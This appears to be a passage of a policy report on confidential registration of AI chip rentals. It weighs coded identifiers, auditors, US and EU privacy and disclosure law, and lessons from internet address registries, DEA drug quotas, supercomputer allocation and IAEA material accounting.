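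A court could also order the authority to release the data, as US courts did with drug companies' reports of opioid sales. This could happen even in a lawsuit that doesn't involve A.

### Codes in place of names

The provider could keep the names and send the authority records with coded identifiers, such as "customer 7F31, 15.8 million TPP, since 1 October". How well this protects A depends on how the provider makes the code. A plain hash of a company registration number gives almost no protection. Dutch registration numbers have eight digits, so an ordinary laptop could hash all of the at most 100 million possibilities in minutes and find the match.

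A random code, with the list of names stored securely at the provider, avoids this problem, but a second provider would give A a different random code, and the authority couldn't tell that both rentals belonged to the same company. If all the providers instead hashed registration numbers together with one shared secret key, A's codes would match everywhere. But anyone who stole the key from any provider could identify every customer. An independent office could hold the key and issue the codes, though that office would learn who was asking about whom. Egan and Heim point to cryptographic methods that let providers compare customer lists without showing them to each other.

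Even if the code for customer A is unbreakable, the other details in the row may identify it. For example, only one chatbot retailer may have rented 1,000 chips in Johor on 1 October and advertised for engineers there. Recording only a yes or no on whether the 12 million TPP limit is exceeded reveals less, but then the authority can't add up rentals.

Under this arrangement, A loses little if somebody breaks into the authority. A break-in at the provider exposes the names of that provider's customers alone, and most of those names were already in its billing system. The additional loss is the information the registry made the provider collect beyond what billing requires, such as directors' home addresses and identity numbers.

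A dishonest employee at the provider could sell customer A's file or, at A's request, leave A out of the report. The provider can deposit a monthly commitment to its full customer list, mixed with a secret random number so that outsiders can't guess the contents. It then can't rewrite the list later, though it could still leave A out from the start.

A court order would go to the provider and could cover only one customer's file, leaving the others undisclosed. Storing that file in another country may not protect it, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with the right legal order make a US provider produce data it stores abroad.

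### An auditor between provider and state

Accredited auditors could help make up for a shortage of inspectors. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, BIS has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year. Under the proposal Grunewald developed with Onni Aarne, importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. This could be a large accountancy firm, a testing company such as SGS or a new specialist. BIS would approve the firm's audit plan and could penalise the firm for not carrying it out.

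Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the price of the chips, and BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme. But these figures are for finding missing chips and don't apply well to rentals. If inspectors visited sites strictly in proportion to their chips, a separate site with A's 1,000 chips would get a visit about every 14 months, and A is there for only three months.

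Avellar and Grunewald extend the auditors' work to customer records, but the auditor's report to BIS includes the customer's identity. A more confidential version would have the auditor read the provider's files and send the authority only one of three verdicts: no restricted-country customer is above 12 million TPP, at least one is, or there is not enough evidence to tell. The authority would see A's name only if something was wrong.

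A leak from the authority would then reveal a list of verdicts. A leak from the auditor could be worse than one from a provider, because a firm that audits five competing clouds might store five customer lists. It would be safer for auditors to read the files on the provider's own machines and take away only commitments to them. A court order against the auditor would then also yield little beyond notes, and a lawyer who wanted A's contract would have to go to the provider.

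A corrupt auditor can sell a false verdict as well as customers' names. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so even an honest firm has a commercial reason to be lenient. To find and punish false verdicts, BIS would have to repeat some audits itself or send in a rival firm. The US has adopted a similar but narrower arrangement for chip sales to China. The testing laboratories must meet conflict-of-interest requirements, as Pillsbury notes, but their work doesn't involve seeing customer lists.

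Separate verdicts also miss an order split between two unlinked providers, since both auditors could truthfully report that nobody exceeded the limit.

### When a provider may give the government a name

A registry of named customers may need an act of Congress in the United States. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government customer records without legal process. Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) applied this rule to the Commerce Department's proposal that cloud providers report foreign customers who train certain large models. The Act's definition of a "remote computing service" is nearly the same as the proposal's definition of a cloud provider, so most providers would fall under both. The proposal would have required them to hand over names, addresses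 and means of payment routinely, all of which the Act protects.

The government can still get these facts one customer at a time. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, explains that a subpoena is enough to get a customer's name or payment method, but the government may need a court order to get the internet addresses the customer connected from. In terrorism and counter-intelligence cases, the government can also use a national security letter. The Act's emergency exception covers imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the group saw no way to apply it to ordinary business with foreign customers.

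The Commerce Department had based its proposal on the president's emergency economic powers. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, answered that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. Under the usual rules of interpretation, the privacy law prevails because it is more specific and was passed later than the emergency-powers law, a general statute from the 1970s. Salgado had run Google's dealings with law enforcement, and Litt had been the chief lawyer of the US intelligence director's office. They acknowledged that the department might have an answer, but it had not published one. No court has had to decide the question because the proposal never took effect.

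The conflict concerns reporting to the government. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that the Act doesn't stop a rule from making providers keep records, so a registry that providers hold and disclose under subpoena would fit current law. A coded row is less certain to fit, because the Act protects information "pertaining to" a customer, and a code for customer A arguably pertains to A.

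The Act also lets providers give customer records, other than the contents of communications, to private parties. An auditor can therefore read records that BIS can't collect in bulk, although a court might object if the auditor were merely BIS's agent. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule similarly pass names from one company to another. The Act, which Congress wrote to restrain the government, barely restricts such transfers.

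### A hotel register in Los Angeles

The US Constitution gives the provider some protection of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance that required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for six months. The Court struck down the inspection clause by five votes to four because the Fourth Amendment entitles a hotelier to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished for refusing it.

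This requirement is modest. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and the hotelier must comply or ask a judge to cancel it. If the officer fears that the register will disappear in the meantime, the police can guard it. The ruling did not change the hotelier's duty to keep a register. A US compute registry could let inspectors ask for A's file in much the same way, as long as the provider could object first.

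The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" businesses, but in *Patel* it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Cloud computing isn't one of them. If Congress adopted the licensing of cloud providers that Heim and colleagues suggest, the government might argue that they should qualify too, though the Court wasn't persuaded that hotels qualified merely because they need licences.

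None of this gives A a right to object. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of his account. The Court later made an exception for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, but records of a company's chip rentals are more like bank records. For protection, A depends on statutes, its contract and its provider's willingness to contest demands for the records.

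### Secrecy after the record arrives

Once an agency holds A's row, anyone may request it under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had requested food-stamp spending figures for individual shops, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold them. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The shops didn't have to prove that publication would cause them substantial competitive harm.

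A compute registry's form should state that the information companies submit will be kept confidential. A company would also have to keep the information confidential itself, because it can't easily claim that the size of a new cluster is confidential after announcing it in a press release. The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information allows an agency to withhold such records but doesn't require it to. A separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, prohibits officials from revealing the information without legal authority. An official who does so faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal.

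Export law is stricter but covers fewer kinds of documents. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to withhold licence applications, licence decisions, requests for classifications and advisory opinions, and evidence from investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. A routine registry entry unconnected to a licence or investigation isn't clearly on that list, though Congress could add it with a one-sentence amendment.

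The clause keeps records from the public but not from the rest of the government. The chair or senior opposition member of a responsible congressional committee can ask for them, and agencies share information for enforcement. Shipping declarations show how widely records can be shared without being made public. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read these declarations, though the public can't, and propose a secure platform that would let accredited auditors read them too.

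### Birth dates and the European rule

If A is Dutch, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the director's birth date and home address in A's file, but mostly not the chip count and start date. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

Under the European rule, the fields that Egan and Heim list are hard to justify for every customer but easier to justify for the few above a high threshold. A provider could also check a director's passport, record the date and result, and destroy the copy. By contrast, the 2024 US proposal would have required providers to keep foreign customers' details, including the time of each access, for two years after an account closed or was last used. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought this was inconsistent with the European rule.

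A provider in the EU can't justify sending the data to the US government just by citing an American regulation. If it relies on a legal duty to process the data, that duty must come from EU or national law, and a foreign agency's demand needs an international agreement or some other basis in the EU's data protection regulation. This strengthens the case for letting A's provider report to the Dutch authorities. The EU also couldn't open a register of A's owners to everyone without a strong reason. In 2022 its Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' ultimate owners, because it found that the rule intruded too seriously on the owners' private lives.

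### Who ends up in the registry

Civil-liberties groups worry that identity checks would affect people who have nothing to do with large AI projects. The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers, but a provider can only find out who is foreign by asking every customer. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected providers to demand passports or residence permits from Americans and keep copies to satisfy auditors, which would create files on journalists and dissidents, among others. It also warned that these files would attract the hackers the proposal was meant to hinder. It asked the department to specify which documents are acceptable and to require providers to destroy the copies promptly.

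Industry made the same complaint for a different reason. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, objected to the work of verifying every actual or potential customer. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) added that providers don't readily have the information the rule on AI training would have required them to report. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* pointed out that senior managers might be personally liable for mistakes, which would give them a reason to collect too much information.

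A size threshold addresses much of this, because the provider can sort customers by chip-hours before asking any of them for proof of identity. Egan and Heim expected only a handful of customers to meet it. They cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, and noted that anyone spending that much already negotiates with a sales team and probably undergoes a credit check. BSA, which represents software companies, accepted customer checks for AI on a similar condition, that they focus on the most capable models.

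How useful the reply is depends on the threshold, which a government can lower. The 2023 executive order's limit for reporting a training run was 10²⁶ operations, which Heim and colleagues estimated as about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. The November 2026 limit is 759 H100s for any length of time, though it counts only computing for companies from restricted countries. Customer A's rental comes to about $4.3 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and its provider still has to find out who owns it to know whether the limit applies.

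Vague triggers cover more models even when the numerical threshold stays the same. The 2024 proposal referred to models with "potential capabilities that could be used" in malicious cyber activity, and the Center for Democracy & Technology couldn't identify a large model that this would exclude. A provider can use its own billing records to apply a limit in TPP or chip-hours, but to apply a capability test it would have to ask the customer what its model can do, and perhaps ask to see the model.

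## Proving need and renewing it: internet addresses, controlled drugs and supercomputer time

A compute registry would show that customer A has 1,000 chips, but not whether A has any use for them. Some authorities that ration a scarce resource apply a rule of documented need, granting the resource only to applicants who show evidence that they will use it. Many of these authorities require new evidence before they grant more. An official deciding whether to license a large rental could ask A for contracts with shops, traffic forecasts and records of how busy its current chips are.

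Internet registries, US drug regulators and public supercomputing centres have required applicants to prove their need, and to renew that proof, for decades. Their records show what evidence reviewers ask for, how much applicants disclose by supplying it, and how some applicants cheat.

### Internet addresses in North America

Every device connected directly to the internet needs an address that no other device uses. The older format, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and they have run short. Five regional registries distribute addresses and record who holds them. The American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN), a non-profit, covers the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean. Its *Number Resource Policy Manual* (2026) sets out its tests of need. The current version took effect on 3 March 2026 (Diego, 2026, *NRPM 2026.1*).

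ARIN now issues ordinary IPv4 addresses only from a waiting list, as blocks become available. A company that can't wait may buy addresses from another company, but ARIN must approve the transfer.

| Request | Proof of need | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First block from the waiting list | None for 256 addresses; a 24-month plan for more | 1,024 addresses |
| Further block from the waiting list | At least 80% of all present addresses in use, and at least 50% of every block | 1,024 addresses, and none for a company that holds more than 4,096 |
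| Purchase from another holder | A documented plan to use half the new block within 24 months, and usually half of present addresses in use | Whatever the plan supports |
| Merger or takeover | None, only proof of the takeover | Whatever the acquired company held |
| Temporary block for an experiment | A public description of the experiment and its aims | One year, renewable |

The second row has two percentages because high use of one block can mask low use of another. Suppose the same test applied to chips, and A had 800 at one site, with 90 per cent in use, and 200 at another, with 45 per cent in use. A would pass the overall test, with 81 per cent of its chips in use, but the smaller site would fail. A would have to put more of that site's chips to use before requesting more.

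Addresses that a provider passes on to customers count as used. ARIN therefore expects the provider to keep a documented justification for each customer's addresses and may ask to see it at any time. A provider can't show need by giving addresses to customers who get no network service with them, as ARIN's chief executive explained to network operators (Curran, in *An update on the AfriNIC situation*). A compute authority would need a similar rule for resellers, since a reseller can always show that it has passed its chips on to somebody.

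ARIN may review a holder's use of its addresses when the holder asks for more, when ARIN suspects fraud or a breach of policy, or without any reason if it hasn't completed a full review in the previous 24 months. But it can't find that a holder has failed to meet a two-year plan until the two years are over. Customer A rents for 90 days, so a review on that timetable would come long after A had left.

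### What the applicant hands over

A 2006 post on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, described the proof that some applicants sent to registries: detailed network diagrams, purchase orders for equipment, sales histories with projections, and customer lists. Equivalent proof from A would reveal far more than its declaration. A rival would learn something from "Retail chatbot, 1,000 chips", but with A's forecasts and signed contracts it would also know which shops to call.

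ARIN collects these justifications but does not publish them, according to its *Registry Data Description*. It also offers applicants a *Non-Disclosure Agreement* that covers network plans, usage forecasts and deployment schedules. The agreement does not name customer lists, but the two sides can agree to add them. The applicant must mark every page as proprietary.

The protection ends three years after ARIN receives the documents, and it does not cover disclosure under a court order. ARIN may destroy the papers after three years, but the *Registry Data Description* commits it to keeping records of its grants permanently. So an applicant who wants a document gone should ask for it back, as the agreement allows. Three years of protection would be enough for A's Christmas forecast, but perhaps not for its contracts with the shops, some of which may run longer.

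In 2012 Jack Bates complained that ARIN wanted equipment details for each of a provider's management devices and information on every customer, including those with a single address. He asked what provider could legally and ethically give that out, and whether it would sit in an archive until someone stole it. DeLong (2012), in *Squeezing IPs out of ARIN*, answered that providers should allow for such disclosures in their terms of service and send the data under a non-disclosure agreement. The reply on the NANOG mailing list was that ARIN hadn't suggested one, and that the provider had already justified its 2,048 addresses without the customers' names.

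If that is right, ARIN asked for the most sensitive evidence when it no longer needed that evidence. A compute authority could decide in advance to ask for totals first, then for a sample of contracts with customer names blacked out, and for the names only if the sample raised doubts. It should also offer confidentiality terms before it asks for anything, because small applicants may not know they can request them.

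ARIN requires a provider that passes on eight or more addresses to publish the recipient's name in a public directory within seven days, although the provider may withhold the names of residential customers. Network operators use the directory to find whoever can fix a fault or stop an attack. The public has no comparable need to know who rents A's chips, so a compute authority could require similar records without making them public.

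### Eleven invented companies

Amir Golestan ran Micfo, a web-hosting company in South Carolina. *Charleston County Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina) reports that when Micfo no longer qualified for more internet addresses, he created fake companies to apply for them. ARIN (2021) describes the 11 companies' deceptive websites and the notarised affidavits from officers who didn't exist. Prosecutors put the total at about 757,760 addresses, worth between $9.9 million and $14.4 million.

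The shell companies hid that one buyer was getting all the addresses, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech CEO Pleads to Wire Fraud in IP Address Scheme* (2021). A test of need could not reveal this while ARIN read each application separately. ARIN's staff discovered the scheme in late 2018, when they reviewed transfer requests from both Micfo and one of the fake companies. ARIN thinks Golestan let this happen by mistake.

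Requiring notarised documents made the fraud easy to prove, although it had not kept the fake companies out. Golestan pleaded guilty to 20 counts of wire fraud on the second day of the trial, after a former employee and notary testified to being told to certify false documents. He received a five-year prison sentence. By then ARIN had recovered 532,000 addresses, and the court ordered Micfo to forfeit some of its remaining rights, according to ARIN's *Micfo's Amir Golestan Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison* (2023). ARIN did not take back addresses that buyers outside its region had bought in good faith.

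The scheme would also work with chips. Eleven shell companies could each rent 758 H100s, just under the 12 million TPP limit, and together control 8,338 chips. ARIN recovered most of its addresses, but if investigators found these companies a year later, they couldn't recover the chip-hours already used. A compute authority would therefore have to compare applications before granting them, looking for shared owners, payment accounts, addresses or engineers. ARIN's registry is a poor model for this because it treats every registered organisation as independent, even when several belong to the same group.

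ARIN does have one rule against using the same evidence twice. An applicant that wants ARIN addresses for use in another region must have an officer attest that it hasn't used the same services and facilities to justify a request to another registry. ARIN may also demand a list of the applicant's holdings in that region. When Customer A rents from a second provider, it could similarly state that it hasn't already used the same traffic to justify its first 1,000 chips. An honest mistake would be discovered quickly, and although a deliberately false statement might not be, the person who signed it could go to prison.

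### Addresses meant for Africa

The African registry, AFRINIC, gave Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles, about 6.2 million internet addresses in four blocks between 2013 and 2016. AFRINIC's contract, as quoted on the NANOG mailing list, limits a holder to the "need" it justified in its application. Another clause, in AFRINIC's *Registration Service Agreement (RSA)*, requires a holder to report when its need has ended and to surrender the addresses within 15 days.

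After an audit in 2020, AFRINIC asked Cloud Innovation how it was using its addresses. Cloud Innovation mostly leased them to others, and most of the use was outside Africa. AFRINIC likens this to granting land for a hotel and finding a shopping centre on it. It argues that the addresses it issues must stay in use in Africa unless a policy expressly allows otherwise. Cloud Innovation denies that the contract requires this.

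AFRINIC could check where addresses were used partly because internet routing is public. *AFRINIC And The Stability Of The Internet Number Registry System* (Curran, 2021) explains how a superficial check could have failed. A provider in South Africa announced whole blocks of Cloud Innovation's addresses, so they appeared to be in use there. Providers in Hong Kong and the United States announced smaller pieces of the same blocks. Routers follow the more specific announcement, so most of the traffic went abroad. Curran, who heads ARIN, openly supported AFRINIC in the dispute. In 2013, ARIN had refused a request for more than a million addresses from a company related to Cloud Innovation because the owner, Lu Heng, withheld information and gave inconsistent answers.

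There is no public routing table for chips. If A's contract is with a provider in Johor and the shops' traffic comes from Europe, only the provider or its network carriers could notice.

The audit may have been right, but acting on it nearly destroyed the registry. AFRINIC terminated Cloud Innovation's membership in July 2021. Within about two weeks, the company had a court order freezing up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts. A judge annulled the order that October. By AFRINIC's count, the company has brought more than 25 cases in the Supreme Court of Mauritius. Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) blames the collapse on the attempt to take the addresses back, not on the original grant. It calls Cloud Innovation's legal tactics unethical, but describes AFRINIC as just as destructive for trying to put a company out of business to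 enforce a territorial rule. The registry went years without a working board until its members elected one in September 2025.

The case is still going. AFRINIC (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation over a publication claiming that it had approved the leasing of addresses. The company's July 2025 petition to wind up the registry was also still before the court. AFRINIC has, however, resumed its policy meetings, and compliance was on the agenda in Cape Town in November (ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*).

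A compute authority that grants capacity for a declared purpose should expect the same dispute. Suppose a company obtains 1,000 chips for a retail chatbot and a year later is using 400 of them to answer questions for a bank. The authority might treat this as a breach, though the company would call it growth. ARIN avoids part of the problem with an explicit rule that holders may use addresses outside ARIN's region only if they do real business in the region and use at least 1,024 addresses there. A grant of computing could likewise list the changes a holder may make freely, those it must report and those that need a new application.

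A holder can contest the expiry of a grant, even though expiry looks easier than revocation because the holder has to justify an extension. On 1 December 2021 AFRINIC told Cloud Innovation that its membership would end with the year, and two days later the company obtained an order preventing this. ARIN's temporary address blocks for experiments are harder to contest, because the holder knows from the start that they must go back after a year unless ARIN approves an extension. ARIN can also withdraw them at once if the holder uses them commercially. A 90-day rental already has an end date, so an authority could attach its review to the renewal and leave the current term alone, since cutting A off in mid-December would also shut down every shop's chatbot.

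### Europe stops asking

The RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, gave up most of its needs test. In September 2012 it reached its last large reserve of addresses, and from then on each member could get only one final block of 1,024, however many it needed. Members still had to document the need for every assignment to a customer. Tore Anderson, a Norwegian network engineer, proposed dropping this requirement, arguing that the paperwork no longer saved addresses because almost no free ones remained. The RIPE community accepted his proposal in February 2014.

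Opponents worried about speculators and about trade with North America. They were right about trade, because ARIN allows transfers only to registries with compatible needs-based policies. To receive American addresses, European buyers had to pass a light test after all, by showing a plan to use at least half of the addresses within five years. ARIN gives its own buyers 24 months.

Gaming continued after the test was dropped, with some companies opening several membership accounts to collect a final block through each. A flat ration per member takes little work to run and requires no confidential forecasts, but it gives people a reason to open extra memberships, just as Golestan had a reason to set up extra companies.

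Anderson's argument applies fairly well to chips. Providers sell computing in a market, so a company's willingness to pay $4.3 million for 90 days is some evidence that it needs the computing. But the price doesn't show what the computing is for, since a company training a forbidden model would pay as much or more. A needs test for computing would be useful mainly for checking the declaration, and an authority should collect evidence of need only if it intends to compare that evidence with the declared use.

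### Quotas for controlled drugs

Private companies make and own controlled drugs in the United States, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits how much of each Schedule I and Schedule II substance the country may produce in a year. Schedule II covers drugs with accepted medical uses and a high risk of abuse, such as oxycodone, fentanyl and amphetamine.

Firms that turn raw drug into tablets apply by 1 April for permission to buy it the following year, and the firms that make the raw drug apply by 1 May for permission to produce it. They report their stocks and what they bought, sold or used in the current year and the two before it, and estimate what they'll need next. The DEA compares these filings with the Food and Drug Administration's estimate of medical need, proposes a national total and invites comments. It then divides the total into quotas for individual companies. A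 company whose sales grow faster than expected can ask for a larger quota during the year.

The DEA publishes the national totals but treats each company's quota as confidential. A compute authority could do the same with declared capacity, as long as each total covered enough customers to hide any one customer's figure.

These filings can also be checked without knowing what patients do with the drug. A company's opening stock plus what it made or bought should equal what it sold, used or destroyed plus its closing stock. Chip-hours can be checked in a similar way. A provider with 5,000 chips has 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the hours it declares as rented, used by itself, idle or lost to repairs must add up to that number. A provider that left A out would have to hide 2.16 million chip-hours, most likely under "idle", where a power meter could show that the chips were running.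 An auditor could check the sum from totals, without any customer's name.

The data still have to be accurate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that the DEA had missed its deadlines for setting quotas every year from 2001 to 2014. It estimated that 44 per cent of the 2011 records in the DEA's quota system might contain errors, as might 10 per cent of the 2012 records.

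### Past sales as proof of need

The Justice Department's inspector general examined the opioid quotas in a 2019 review of the DEA's efforts against diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. The amount of oxycodone the DEA allowed manufacturers to produce had grown by about 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, while opioid overdose deaths were rising. The DEA didn't cut the oxycodone quota significantly until 2017, when it reduced it by 25 per cent. The inspector general found that the agency was slow to respond and had not made good use of its own data to spot diversion.

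Past sales are weak evidence of legitimate need, because a tablet diverted to illegal use still counts as a sale. If the authority sets next year's limit from this year's sales, diversion helps justify more production. In 2018 Congress told the DEA to estimate the diversion of five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl, and to reduce their quotas accordingly.

Records of busy chips have the same weakness. If A secretly trained a model on 300 of its chips, the records would show high use, and A could cite them when asking for more chips. Under a rule like ARIN's 80 per cent threshold, the undeclared work would count in A's favour. A would have to show need with evidence other than metered use, such as the number of shops it has under contract.

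A quota can also go unused while people lack the drug. During a shortage of amphetamine medicines, the DEA and the Food and Drug Administration said in August 2023 that manufacturers had sold only about 70 per cent of their quota for 2022 and could have made roughly a billion more doses. The agencies gave the industry's total but kept each company's figures confidential, so patients and pharmacists could not tell which companies held the unused quota.

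### Opioid sales in the newspapers

Manufacturers and distributors also report individual sales of many controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS, which shows how much of a drug each pharmacy received and from whom. The DEA kept this information confidential. After thousands of cities, counties and other plaintiffs sued drug companies over the opioid crisis, a federal judge in Ohio, Dan Polster, required the DEA to give them data for 2006 to 2014. A protective order barred the plaintiffs from publishing it.

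The Washington Post and HD Media, a West Virginia newspaper company, asked counties in the lawsuit for the data under state public-records laws. The drug companies said publication would reveal their business to competitors, and the DEA said it would harm investigations. Polster refused to allow the release in 2018. In June 2019 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit overturned his decision two to one. It found that the companies and the DEA had not shown good cause for a complete ban, and it doubted that years-old sales figures could do much commercial harm. The Post reported the next month that companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012.

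Publication served the public well in this case, but it shows that an agency's promise of secrecy may give a company little protection. The newspapers got the data through counties that had copies, not through a request to the DEA, which wasn't a defendant. A's file could become public the same way if several states sued a cloud provider and obtained a compute registry as evidence. An authority can limit what is disclosed by keeping less detail and destroying records sooner. ARCOS could show a pharmacy's individual purchases years later because the DEA had kept them.

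A newer use of ARCOS is more helpful for confidential checking. A distributor used to see only its own sales to a pharmacy, so a pharmacy could divide a suspicious order among several suppliers. Since 2018 the law has required the DEA to tell distributors how many of them supply each pharmacy and the total quantity of opioids that pharmacy receives. The DEA doesn't have to name the other suppliers.

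Two compute providers face the same problem when A rents 700 chips from each. A similar service could tell each one that A has two providers and 22.2 million TPP in total. But with only two providers, each can subtract its own share and find the exact size of the other's contract. A safer service would report only whether A's total was above 12 million TPP. It would still need both providers to use the same identifier for A, and it wouldn't help if A used a shell company for the second rental.

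### Hours on a public supercomputer

Researchers were proving their need for computing time long before the AI boom. ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation, gives them credits for machines at universities and research centres. Under the 2025 rules, a short project description was enough for up to 400,000 credits, a one-page proposal for up to 1.5 million, and a three-page proposal reviewed by a panel for up to 3 million. Anyone who wanted more had to apply in one of two yearly rounds, with a proposal of up to ten pages and evidence of how well the software ran.

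Larger requests therefore require more proof, and most applicants never write the long version. Reviewers ask whether the methods suit the research and whether the applicant would use the machines efficiently. They don't judge the project's scientific merit again if a funding agency has already reviewed it. A compute authority could divide the work in the same way. For example, if a bank regulator had already approved a bank's fraud-detection system, it could confirm that to the authority, and the bank wouldn't have to explain the system twice.

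INCITE, the US Department of Energy's programme for its largest open-science machines, allocates up to 60 per cent of their available time. Projects can last up to three years but must apply for renewal each year. Scientists review the research, and staff at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories check whether the software can run at the required scale. The machines' scheduling software records how many node-hours each job uses, and project leaders report progress each quarter. A reviewer deciding on a renewal can compare the hours used with the results, including published papers.

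Applicants calculate the node-hours they need by multiplying the number of runs by the nodes and hours for each run. To support the calculation, they usually show how fast their program runs on different numbers of nodes. Customer A could do something similar. If it expects 1,600 messages a second at its Christmas peak and each chip can answer two a second, it needs 800 chips, or 1,000 if it wants to keep a fifth of them spare. The authority could test the rate per chip by running invented messages about shoes on one chip. It would not see any shopper's prompts, and if A kept control of the test machine, it would not see the model's weights either. The forecast of 1,600 messages a second would still depend on A's contracts and past traffic.

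Public programmes offer little confidentiality. They list each award's project leader, institution, topic and size, and they expect researchers to publish their results. Companies can keep their work on the Energy Department's machines private, generally by paying the full cost, but academics can't. Publication makes renewal much easier to judge, because other scientists can read the papers and see whether the computing produced useful results. A has no papers to show, and it will become less willing to explain how its chatbot works as the chatbot improves.

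An accurate count of computing hours doesn't prove that they were used honestly either. In 2014 the National Science Foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers that the foundation funded at two universities. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000, and claimed to be running tests. The universities said they had not authorised any such tests and ended the researcher's access, and the government suspended the researcher from federal awards.

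### If customer A had to prove its need

ARIN can refuse addresses because holders don't own them. Under its manual, holders may use addresses only for the purpose stated in the request and only while they keep to the agreement. A supercomputing centre can refuse time simply because it runs the machine. A private provider owns its chips, so an authority needs a law to stop it renting 1,000 of them to A. Drug quotas show that such a law is possible for private property, but Congress first had to make unauthorised manufacture a crime. The November rule on remote access gives the US government a comparable power only where companies from restricted countries are involved. The rule also abolished the validated end-user scheme, under which data centres disclosed customer information to get chips faster. Nobody currently has the power to require a domestic customer with domestic owners to prove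 its need.

An authority that did have this power would receive inflated requests. If A needs 1,000 chips and expects officials to grant 60 per cent of any request, it will ask for 1,667. Its competitors will do the same, and officials who notice will grant a smaller share next time. An honest applicant that asked for 1,000 would get 600.

The usual remedy is to check how the applicant used its last grant. If A was using only 600 of its 1,000 chips, an authority that wanted 80 per cent in use could renew the grant at 750. NERSC, another Energy Department computing centre, takes computing hours during the year from projects that have fallen far behind their planned use and reassigns them to other projects. But an applicant who expects to lose idle capacity has a reason to keep it busy. A could show 95 per cent use by running its chatbot on yesterday's messages all night. A pharmacy's stock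 of tablets is harder to fake because an inspector can count them.

Evidence that A can't manufacture alone would help. Each shop could confirm to an independent auditor that it has a contract with A and say roughly how much traffic it sends. The auditor would tell the authority only whether the confirmed traffic justified 1,000 chips, within an agreed margin. Because A could invent customers, as Golestan invented officers, the auditor should choose the shops from A's bank records, not from a list A supplies, and contact them directly. The auditor would learn the names of A's customers, so A should be able to reject an auditor that also works for its rivals.

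Even then, the auditor would have confirmed only that A had enough honest business to fill 1,000 chips during the period it checked. A could run the chatbot on 700 chips, by being more efficient than it had admitted, and train a model on the other 300. The shops would truthfully confirm every contract without knowing about the training.

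## Inspecting secret sites: nuclear and chemical declarations

Nuclear and chemical inspectors face much the same difficulty as A's auditor. A genuine civil business may hide a forbidden one, and the site's owner has commercial secrets to protect. The inspectors visit the site and take measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997.

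### Weighing the uranium

The IAEA's basic method is material accounting. Each country divides its nuclear sites into areas and keeps a running account for each. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should show 550 kg. Inspectors then weigh and sample what is there. If they measure 546 kg, the other 4 kg is "material unaccounted for". *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for most countries' agreements, requires the agency to state this figure and its limits of accuracy for each area.

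A gap of 4 kg between a plant's records and its measured stock may be only measurement error if the measurements could be wrong by 5 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. A large plant that recovers plutonium from spent fuel can handle 8,000 kg a year, so an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. In 2003 Japan reported a gap of 206 kg in the books of its Tokai plant, about 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant had handled since 1977. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kg after recalculating how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much had decayed.

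Seals and cameras help where weighing is too slow or too imprecise. An intact seal on a container indicates that nobody has opened it since the last measurement, so inspectors don't need to repeat the measurement. In 2021 the IAEA verified about 27,900 seals with a core group of some 275 inspectors. An older IAEA paper also lists radiation, movement and power monitors among the agency's surveillance devices.

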